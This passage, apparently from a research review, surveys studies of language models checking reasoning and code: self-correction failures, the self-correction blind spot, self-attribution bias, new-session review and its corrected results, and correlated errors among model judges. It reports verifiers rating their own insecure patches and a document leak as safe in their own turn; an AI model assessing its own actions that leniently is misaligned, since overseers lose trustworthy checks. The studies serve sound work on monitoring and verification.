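Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, made smaller changes to much longer reasoning. They were auditing a metric that counts a solution only if its answer is right and a verifier approves the reasoning. They took 720 solutions with right answers and changed one number in the middle of each so that it no longer fitted the steps around it. Three verifiers, all allowed to reason before giving a verdict, accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones, so d-prime was roughly zero for this kind of error.

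Long reasoning often contains slips that the generator later corrects, so a verifier might reasonably ignore one stray number. But Taşaltı and colleagues also changed the final answers. In one version, only the final answer was wrong. In the other, they replaced the right number with the same wrong one throughout, so that the reasoning supported it. Two of the verifiers rejected far more solutions when only the final answer was wrong, but accepted the same wrong answer more often when the reasoning agreed with it. The third accepted most wrong answers anyway.

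This is the clearest test of persuasion in these experiments, because a mechanical edit made the reasoning agree with the answer without improving either. The result also explains why the audited metric adds little for recent models. Requiring the verifier's approval lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for older generators and 4.1 for newer ones, because a verifier that mostly checks the answer has little to reject when the answer is already right.

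For a developer who needs the steps checked, hiding the final answer from the verifier may not help much on problems the verifier can solve. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.4 recalculated every number in a shuffled solution and confirmed that they all matched, and its output described the order as merely "not ideal". Checking each step against only the premises it cites, as Ling and colleagues do, seems more promising, because a verifier that sees one step at a time can't use the final answer as a shortcut until it reaches the last step.

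## Judging one's own turn and judging the same work in a fresh context

A developer who wants a model to check its own work can add a follow-up question to the conversation that produced it. The work is then in the model's own turn, the part of the transcript marked as its reply. In a fresh call, the same work is in the user's message. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 kept the work the same and changed only this position. They grew out of an older question about why models often made their answers worse when they tried to correct themselves.

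### Self-correction without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term intrinsic self-correction for a model reviewing and revising its answer without outside feedback. In the paper's experiments, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in context. Earlier papers had reported gains from this procedure, but their experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Accuracy fell when the model self-corrected without the correct answers being used this way.

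| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't tell whether their own reasoning was right. The problem wasn't only that the models stuck to their first answers. On the common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 often dropped a right answer for a wrong option that looked relevant, which in a verifier would count as a false alarm. Llama 2 scored 43.5% when the review prompt told it to report any serious problems, but 58.0% when the prompt told it to verify the answer and explain. The first prompt probably made the model stricter.

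Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks. Some of the reported successes came from giving the model a poor prompt for its first answer and a good one for the revision. Huang and colleagues had earlier found this in a task that required the model to write text containing specified words. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. A better first prompt raised the initial score to 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

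According to Kamoi and colleagues, feedback is the bottleneck because models revise well when they receive reliable feedback but rarely produce it about their own work. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as the list questions in Chain-of-Verification, and systems with reliable tools or a lot of training in correction.

Newer models still follow this pattern to some extent. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gains on a logic problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on it without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. In *SIRIS* (2026), models reviewed their own choices about recommendations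 from a flawed simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Stav and colleagues repeated the reviews in a fresh context, so we can't tell from their results whether the conversation itself was part of the problem. A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't apply that knowledge to its own text.

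### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these two explanations. Each item is a question followed by a wrong answer or a faulty solution. Tsui put the error either in the model's own turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model replied. When a user's message about 1 + 1 included "The answer is 3", one model explained that the answer was 2. When the same sentence was in its own turn, the model ended the reply without comment.

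Let *A* be the share of items on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own turn}}}{A_{\text{user's message}}},$$

and sets it to zero if the model never recovers from errors in the user's message. A value of 1 means that the model recovers only when the error is in the user's message, and a negative value means that it does better with errors in its own turn. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of errors in the user's message and 42.7% in its own turn, so its blind spot there was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%.

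Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. These are the average shares of right final answers:

| Test | Error in own turn | Own turn, then "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| 1,313 school maths problems with planted errors | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
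| 448 harder problems with errors from real model output | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The models could therefore have corrected many of these errors. Tsui attributes their failure to do so to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction data Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", because people write and prefer polished answers. In two large collections of text generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 to 170 such words. Reasoning models also had little or no blind spot. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%. A little of that reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's message, which also lowers the ratio, but most came from the model getting better at correcting errors in its own turn. On school maths, recovery in its own turn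 rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

Tsui also averaged the difference in two small models' internal activity between the two conditions, and found a direction that corresponds to the conversational role. Shifting Llama's activity toward the user-message state raised its recovery on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The text of the prompt didn't change, so this is fairly direct evidence that the role affects correction. The shift reproduced only part of the effect, since the same model recovered from 65.2% of errors that were actually in the user's message. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

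The 64.5% blind spot doesn't show that a verifier misses 64.5% more errors in its own turn, because the models weren't asked to check anything. The model was continuing a reply when the error was in its own turn, but starting a new one when the error was in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the conversation. Every item also contains an error, so the test can't measure false alarms, and a model that reworked every answer after "Wait", including correct ones, would do well on it.

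Most importantly, the models hadn't made these errors themselves. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the dataset. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. Some catches may have come from simply trying the question again, since the test includes only questions the models got wrong the first time. The models missed at least 89% of the errors even in a user's message, so lack of knowledge was probably a bigger problem for them than the role.

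*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) has a similar result from a different setup. Its experiments used the same review prompt whether the reviewer saw its own answer or another model's. On 1,000 maths problems, Qwen3-8B got 783 right alone and 788 after reviewing its own answers. It was right on 254 problems that another small model, Ministral-8B, had got wrong. It still got 253 of these right after reviewing its own answers, and 157 after reviewing Ministral's. Presenting a model's own answer for review in the same way as another model's evidently doesn't make the model much more likely to improve it.

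### Asking for the check

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's recorded thoughts. In the baseline, the claim appeared only there. In the other conditions, an exact copy also appeared in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. They told the model to audit the work in every condition. A correction counted only if the model explicitly named the claim and rejected it.

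Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the claim 53% of the time in the baseline and 93% when the user's message repeated it. On maths, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 0% of claims in the baseline, 3% with the claim copied into a tool's output, 60% with it in a user's message and 87% with it in memory. The best label raised the rejection rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve model-task combinations, and these gains were statistically significant. In the other two, the model already rejected at least two-thirds of the claims in the baseline. Each combination had only 30 items, and choosing the best of several labels makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

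Besides changing the speaker, the copy separates one claim from a long chain of thought and places it just before the audit. To measure the effect of this separation, Chen and colleagues gave one model copies inside brackets or other marks that carried no role. Setting the claim apart produced part of the gain, and the role label produced the rest.

The models often reached the right final answer in the baseline too, without mentioning that an earlier claim was wrong, so changing the label made them report more errors but didn't improve their final answers. The extra reports hardly matter if the pipeline needs only the answer. But when a verifier corrects an error without reporting it, the faulty text may go to the next step unchanged.

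### Rating a patch in three formats

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied a more ordinary kind of check, in which a model rates finished work on a ten-point scale. They compared three formats:

- Same turn: the model writes a patch and rates it in a single reply.
- Previous turn: the patch appears in the transcript as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
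- Fresh context: a new call receives the patch in the user's message, as a proposed solution to the issue.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably in its own turn than in a fresh context. In the study that defines the term, the fresh call still receives the issue description, whereas the reviewer in *Cross-Context Review* (2026) receives neither the generator's instructions nor the conversation.

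Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For code correctness, the models wrote patches for real software issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. The rest of the main data consists of risky actions. Some are insecure patches that models wrote after reading misleading comments planted in the code. Others come from simulated computer use, with scam emails and fake warnings, and from an office simulation in which an assistant with email access can leak confidential documents. Smaller tests used essays, stories and multiple-choice questions.

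For code correctness, they report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose we pick one patch that passes the tests and one that fails. AUROC is the probability that the verifier gives the passing patch the higher rating, with ties counting as half. A verifier that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Adding a point to every rating leaves AUROC unchanged, so it measures discrimination and not strictness. If the ratings follow the bell-curve model, it is related to d-prime by

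$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The last column below uses this formula.

| Where the patch is | AUROC | Approximate d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 3.3 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 1.7 |

In its own turn, the verifier would rank about one pair of patches in ten the wrong way round, compared with one in a hundred in a fresh context. The errors increased because failing patches were rated higher in the model's own turn, while ratings of passing patches changed less. Some of that difference may be due to the scale, since a patch already rated 9 can't rise by much.

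The same model rates the same patches in both positions, so its gaps in knowledge can't explain the difference.

The size of the effect probably varies a lot between datasets, however.

An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a verifier that reads code without running it, which suggests that the failing patches had fairly obvious faults. The corresponding d-prime is imprecise, because any value from 3.1 to 3.6 gives an AUROC that rounds to 0.99. The paper is also inconsistent about which model produced the figures. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the verifier, but the caption of the matching figure describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

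### Labels, fixed examples and longer reasoning

Telling the verifier who wrote the patch made little difference. Khullar and colleagues presented the same insecure patches in a fresh context and said that the verifier had written them, that another model had, or nothing at all. For any given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. The large shifts appeared only when the patch stood in the conversation as the model's own output. (Author labels can matter more in other settings, and so can a model's preference for its own style.)

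The position mattered most when the model had written the patch itself. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's code in the verifier's turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both own-turn formats. If the figure's caption is right, this comparison also switches the verifier from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4, which could explain some of the difference. But they also had every model rate every other model's patches, and the inflated ratings occurred mostly when the verifier and generator were the same model.

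Developers usually evaluate a verifier on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. On these examples, a follow-up question in the same conversation may do as well as a fresh call. But when the verifier checks its own new patches, it may miss many more faults than it did in the test, and a threshold chosen on the test will then be wrong.

The rule didn't hold in the computer-use scenarios, where the ratings shifted even though the verifier hadn't taken the actions. The results for essays the models hadn't written are hard to interpret. According to the paper's text, models more often became lenient when an essay appeared to be theirs, but its table, read as labelled, shows seven of ten models becoming harsher on average.

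Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget while it rated insecure code and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, but the tasks were different. Tsui's models only had to notice an error and reach the right answer to a maths problem, which they can usually do by reworking the problem. Rating the risk of a patch requires more judgment, and a model can use the extra reasoning to defend its first impression. The budget test also covers only one model and one kind of task.

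In one setting, self-attribution made a verifier five times more likely to approve an insecure patch. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 in its own turn. The opposite pattern, with the higher rating in its own turn, was five to ten times less common.

These results don't show whether the verifier got worse at telling insecure patches from safe ones. Khullar and colleagues kept only the insecure patches, so they could not measure false alarms on safe ones. A verifier that had become more lenient about all patches would produce the same fivefold increase. In the same-turn format, the planted comment that led the model to write insecure code is also still in context when the model rates that code, and may affect the rating too.

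If the verifier only became more lenient, stricter instructions might fix it. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript and the action into a new context, which is easy but costs more because the provider can no longer reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. They caution that their tasks were simple and short, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

### Accepting a fix to one's own draft

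Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign that models resist corrections to their own work, as we might expect if they judged it too leniently. They used writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as including a given word or avoiding commas. A model wrote a draft that broke a requirement, and the program confirmed that a small edit would fix the problem without breaking any other requirement it checked. Because the program determined whether the edit was an improvement, a judge model's biases couldn't affect the labels.

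The model that wrote the draft then decided whether to accept the edit, with the task and its draft still in the conversation. A model from a different family made the same decision in a fresh context. Neither model was told that the edit had passed a check. Each model made the decision three times for each of 85 drafts.

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Rejected by author | Rejected by fresh model | Gap |
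|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 points |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall gap runs from −12.9 to +2.7 points. Since a defensive author would produce a positive gap, the interval seems to allow only slight defensiveness. Guey and Bougault are more cautious, saying they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

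Their caution is justified, because the comparison changes the model as well as the context. The authoring models from all four families rejected about 15% of the edits, while the fresh models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. The large negative gaps for Claude and Llama therefore probably reflect strict comparison models rather than unusually lenient authoring models. Excluding those two families would leave 53 drafts, with an average gap of about +4 points. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation between drafts but not for this bias. Having each model judge its own draft in a fresh context would have removed the problem.

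Two earlier pilots also found no effect of authorship. In one, the researchers labeled drafts as the model's own or another model's, and the model accepted 44.3% and 43.5% of the edits respectively. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that labels matter little. Acceptance rates were low mainly because the researchers showed several near-identical edits for each draft, and models rejected many as redundant. The other pilot used real authorship and one edit per draft. Models that had written the draft and fresh models both accepted 84.0% of the edits, but the pilot had only 27 drafts.

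In the main experiment, authors rejected a valid edit 39 times. A model classified 38 of their stated reasons as flaws in the edit and one as a preference for the original. In one case, the edit added a required name but broke a limerick's rhyme scheme. The checking program doesn't check rhyme, so the author may have been right to reject the edit. But stated reasons aren't necessarily the real ones, and a model biased toward its own text could also find a flaw to cite.

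### Finding a fault or agreeing to a fix

The models in Guey and Bougault's experiment had a much easier job than a verifier usually does, because the edit showed them what was wrong. A model that had overlooked a missing word in its own draft only had to look at an edit that added the word. Khullar and colleagues' verifiers, by contrast, had to find the fault in the patch themselves. Chen and colleagues cite work by Tyen and others in which models could repair an error when told its location but couldn't find the error themselves. If judging work in its own turn mainly makes a model less likely to search for faults, the model would give that work inflated ratings and still accept a good edit to it.

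| Experiment | What the model has to do | Whose error it is | Sound work included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui, main test | Correct an error without a request to check | Planted or another model's | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Name and reject a false claim | Planted | No |
| Khullar and colleagues, code correctness | Rate a patch | Its own | Yes |
| Guey and Bougault | Accept or reject one edit | Its own | No, every edit was valid |

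Role labels could also affect the two results in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that most instruction-trained models trust a claim in the user's message more than one in their own turn. When a model reviews an edit to its own draft, the draft is in its own turn and the edit is in the user's message, so this tendency favours the edit. A fresh model receives both in the user's message. The model that wrote the draft could therefore be somewhat biased towards it and still accept as many edits as a fresh model does, because it also trusts the user's message more.

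Rating a work also leaves more room for leniency than judging an edit to it. An author can raise a patch's rating from 4 to 7 without making any specific claim about the patch, but to reject an edit that adds a required word, the author has to prefer a draft that visibly lacks it. The difference might disappear for edits to style or argument, where neither version is clearly right. Guey and Bougault didn't test such edits, or any of the most capable models.

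The explanation about searching for faults is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. A direct test would show the same model its own patches, both in its own turn and in a fresh context, and have it rate them and decide on specific edits each time. Some of the edits would need to be harmful, or the test could miss a real difference in how well authors and fresh verifiers tell good edits from bad ones.

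## Reviewing in a new session: the Cross-Context Review experiment and its correction

Developers who want an independent check are often told to open a new session, paste in the finished work and ask for a review. *Cross-Context Review*, a March 2026 preprint by Song, tested this advice on whole programs and documents. Its first version reported that reviewing in a new session beat every alternative. Song later audited the records and withdrew most of that claim.

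### Four ways to review the same work

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each piece: a wrong fact, a contradiction, a problem that would appear in real use, a passage readers could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, one planted error made a program that counts business days treat Saturday as a working day. Another, in a script about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, credited the protocol to OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

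Claude then reviewed every piece under four conditions, three times each. These are the corrected results, in percent:

| Review | What the reviewer had besides the work | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | Nothing | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | The conversation, including the request | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session with the request | The request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
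| Same session, second review | The conversation, the request and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

F1 combines precision and recall. With five planted errors per piece, a review that lists *n* findings, *m* of which match different planted errors, scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n + 5}.$$

A review with five findings and two matches scores 40%. Reviews in the new session without the request averaged 4.5 findings and 1.4 matches. For reviews of that length, the 1.5-point difference between the first two rows amounts to about one extra match in every 14 reviews. The same-session reviewer found a slightly larger share of the planted errors, and the new session came out ahead only because a larger share of its findings matched.

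This is a weak test of self-attribution bias because the same-session reviewer hadn't made the planted errors in that conversation. The review prompt Song specified also pastes in the work again, so the user's message contains a copy even in the same session.

### What the correction changed

The first version tested only the first of the three runs. The new session without the request beat the single self-review (*p* = 0.008), the new session with the request (*p* = 0.004) and the second self-review (*p* < 0.001). The paper also stated that the ranking held in all three runs, but the run-by-run F1 scores contradict this:

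| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | 25.7 | 28.6 | 19.4 (excluded) | 27.1 |
| New session with the request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

The new session without the request scored highest only in the first run. In the third run, it scored below both the new session with the request and the second self-review.

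Song excluded the third run of the single self-review because 92% of its finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Those descriptions may not have been unedited model output. Excluding the run raised the self-review's average from 24.6% to 27.1%.

The revision then averaged the available runs for each piece and applied the Holm adjustment, which raises *p* values to allow for testing several comparisons. Only the advantage over a second same-session review remained significant, with an adjusted *p* of 0.004. The adjusted values were 0.057 against the new session with the request and 0.26 against the single self-review. The last figure means only that these runs on 30 pieces don't establish a difference, not that the two reviews are equally good.

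Averaging over the runs alone wouldn't have changed the conclusions. With the suspect run included, the unadjusted *p* against the single self-review is 0.021. The same Holm adjustment would give about 0.04 for both that comparison and the one with the request, so excluding the run removed these two results. The exclusion seems justified because the origin of the run's findings is unknown. But the other records from this experiment are also unverified. They contain no raw model output, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp.

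The new session's scores also vary suspiciously between runs. Its three runs matched 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors. If each error independently had a 27% chance of being matched, the standard deviation of these counts would be only about five. Something other than chance probably changed between the runs. Song didn't record the prompts that the sessions actually received, so it's hard to find out what changed.

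Song had also used the method on the paper itself. One new session found 15 errors in the draft, and a later one found 10 more in the references, including invented author names. Neither session caught the false statement about the ranking. A reviewer would have needed the run-by-run scores as well as the draft to catch it.

### Other differences between the reviews

Comparing the first two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation, because the new session also lacks the original request. The comparison that still held after the correction involves even more differences. The second same-session reviewer also sees the first review and is prompted to focus "on parts you did not point out before". That instruction could lower its score by discouraging it from repeating correct findings.

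According to the revision, the reviews also differed in language, with both new-session conditions producing English and both same-session conditions Korean. The revision argues that language can't explain everything, because reviews from the new session with the request were also in English but scored lower than those from the new session without it. But Song's follow-up paper says that in the first run, 20 of the 30 reviews from the new session without the request were in English, while reviews from the other conditions were mostly in Korean. If that is right, the argument fails for the first run, which had the largest advantage.

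It isn't clear whether the language difference raises or lowers the scores. Claude may reason better in English, but the program that matches findings to planted errors compares each finding's wording with a Korean description. A finding needs at least two points to match, and it can earn three for naming the exact line, up to four for shared keywords and one for the right error type. A reviewer can therefore get credit for criticising the right line for the wrong reason, but may get none for correctly explaining the error in English if the line given is wrong. Real defects that nobody planted count as false positives.

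Absolute scores from this benchmark are therefore hard to interpret. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, repeated the new-session review without the request, this time in Korean and with a revised matching program. The review scored 37.6%, up from 28.6%. Song attributes the increase to the matching and says that rescoring the original reviews gives similar values. However, the new reviews also listed 9.3 findings on average, up from 4.5, and the matching program doesn't affect how many findings a review lists.

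### Withholding the request

In October 2026, Song added reviewers from other developers in another single-author preprint, which builds on three earlier ones. The paper covers 900 sessions, of which 360 are the original Claude reviews. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash provided the rest, each reviewing the same pieces with and without the original request. None of them saw the conversation. F1 scores again, in percent:

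| Reviewer in a new session | With the request | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8 | 28.6 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 29.0 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | 27.0 | +3.0 |

Withholding the request seems to have done little harm and may have helped. But Song tested only Claude's change for significance, and it narrowly missed in the revised paper. Song also left out 14 failed cross-model sessions, eight of them from Flash without the request. Counting failures as zero shrinks Flash's gain to 0.9 points.

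Withholding the request improved both recall and precision only for Claude. For the three models from other developers, it raised recall and slightly lowered precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall, for instance, rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, while its precision fell from 30.6% to 29.2%. These three models may simply have reported problems more readily when they had no stated requirements to check against.

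The planted errors also make the request less useful than it would be in many real reviews. A reviewer can see that a program miscounts Saturdays without knowing exactly what the user asked for. An experiment to measure how much withholding the request weakens a review would need more errors like the one in the customer export, which a reviewer can catch only by reading the request.

### Adding a different model

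No single review by another model scored significantly better than Claude's review in a new session. Combining two reviews and counting the planted errors that at least one matched gives a clearer result. Neither new-session reviewer in this comparison had the request.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors matched |
|---|---|
| Claude in the same session, twice | 53 of 150 (35.3%) |
| Claude in new sessions, twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
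| Claude and GPT-5.4, each in a new session | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair beat two new Claude sessions by 14 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0, adjusted *p* = 0.006). However, these counts come from a favourable choice of runs. With other combinations of runs, the mixed pair matched as few as 44.7% and two Claude sessions as few as 30.0%.

GPT-5.4 may also be the better reviewer. It matched 64 errors in a single review, as many as Claude did in two. On the 29 pieces for which every session succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that isn't significant (adjusted *p* = 0.184). A developer could therefore get most of the improvement by using GPT-5.4 twice. GPT-5.4 also ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of its findings mentioned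 the answer files, but it could still have read them.

Counting only matched errors also ignores the false alarms that an extra review adds. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, adding a second new-session review by Claude raised recall from 52.9% to 62.0% but lowered F1 from 37.6% to 26.3%. F1 fell partly because the scoring counts a correct finding against precision when the second review repeats it. Removing duplicates from the paper's averages gives an F1 of about 41% for one review and 35% for two. The second review still added nearly ten supposed false positives for each new match.

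Another model can have its own gaps. In the follow-up, a keyword search, which nobody checked by hand, attributed 187 of the 1,995 false positives from the other developers' models to the models' training. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that one of the generator's features or tools didn't exist.

Song also looked for the benefit in existing data from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of correct and faulty model responses. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed recall by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). Mixing models raised both recall and the false-alarm rate on GPT-4's responses and lowered both on Llama 2's. In that data, changing the model seems to have changed the strictness of the check at least as much as its coverage.

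### What a fresh context leaves in place

If the conversation kept Claude from noticing certain errors, a review in a new session should find different ones. Song compared the two reviews using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of planted errors that both reviews matched divided by the number that at least one matched.

| Two reviews of the same piece | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude, both in the same session as the work | 61.8% |
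| Claude, one in the same session and one in a new session | 59.9% |
| Claude, both in new sessions | 52.2% |
| Claude in a new session and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude in a new session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

Moving Claude to a new session didn't noticeably change which errors it found. A same-session and a new-session review overlapped more than two new-session reviews did. Overlap was lower when the model changed, as we'd expect if different models miss different errors. But overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds, and Flash found few. The uneven Claude runs may also have lowered the overlap between new-session reviews.

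A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found that models often make the same mistakes even when they share no context. It compared the answers of over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, usually with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, but a verifier that chooses the same wrong option as the generator is just as misleading in those cases.

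Models from the same developer shared more errors, though on the first leaderboard having the same developer added only about two percentage points after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across developers. Swapping one leading model for another may therefore provide less independence than expected.

Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, treating their answers as the answer key for grading the other models. Each judge answered the questions without seeing the work it would grade, like the verifiers that solve a problem before reading the candidate answer. The judges still overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever they had chosen it too. The overestimate was often larger when the judge and the graded model came from the same developer.

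Correlated errors also limit what a panel of verifiers can add. In a set of ten model judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They estimate that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges, which is also what the usual formula for equally correlated votes gives:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

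At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between language models and decision models, a different kind of judge, and the pattern persisted in the vendors' higher-tier models.

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026), another preprint without peer review, makes the theoretical case. If a verifier's verdict contains no information about correctness beyond the work itself and a set of shared blind spots, then repeating the check can't reveal more than those blind spots allow. Brilliant argues that a fresh context "partially resets" them and that a different family of models has different ones. The paper reports no experiment measuring how much of the problem each remedy removes.

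### Evidence from other groups

No independent group seems to have repeated Song's comparison of same-session and new-session reviews. Two other studies from 2026 tested code reviews in which the reviewer received the work without the author's conversation.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and review both their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, couldn't run the code, and wrote the final program. Hidden tests then checked the result.

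| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |

A second call to the same model raised GPT-5.5's score by 12.9 points, so review can help even when the same model wrote the draft. Switching to a different model helped when Claude was the reviewer and did harm when GPT-5.5 was. The simplest explanation is that Claude was better at these problems, but Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the pairing from the difference in skill. A reviewer that writes the final program can also replace the draft with its own solution. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method of Claude's with one that failed. At least one "fix" didn't involve judging the solution, since Claude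 only removed formatting marks that had kept the test program from reading it.

The other study asked for verdicts and included correct code, so it can measure how well reviewers tell faulty code from correct code separately from how strict they are. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) paired 1,090 faulty implementations with correct ones that the same model had written for the same request. Ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations with authorship hidden. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code. The three OpenAI models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. For every reviewer, the rejection rate for faulty code exceeded the rate for correct code by at most 15 percentage points.

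Approval from one of the lenient reviewers is therefore very weak evidence that the code is correct. By Bayes' rule, it can multiply the odds that the code is correct by at most 1 divided by the share of faulty code the reviewer accepts. For a reviewer that accepts 77% of faulty code, this limit is 1.3, so approval would raise a 50% chance of being correct to at most 57%.

These reviewers did far worse than the fresh verifier in Khullar and colleagues' experiment, which ranked passing patches above failing ones about 99% of the time. The faulty code was probably harder to recognise here. Coding agents had submitted it as finished, usually after running their own tests, so many of the obvious faults would already have been gone. Cuadron and Gupta didn't have the agents review their code in the original conversation, so their results don't show whether that would have been worse still. They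 found that after an outside message told the agents only that verification had failed, the agents repaired a third to a half of their missed errors in one round.

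## Earlier scores and repairs left in the verifier's context

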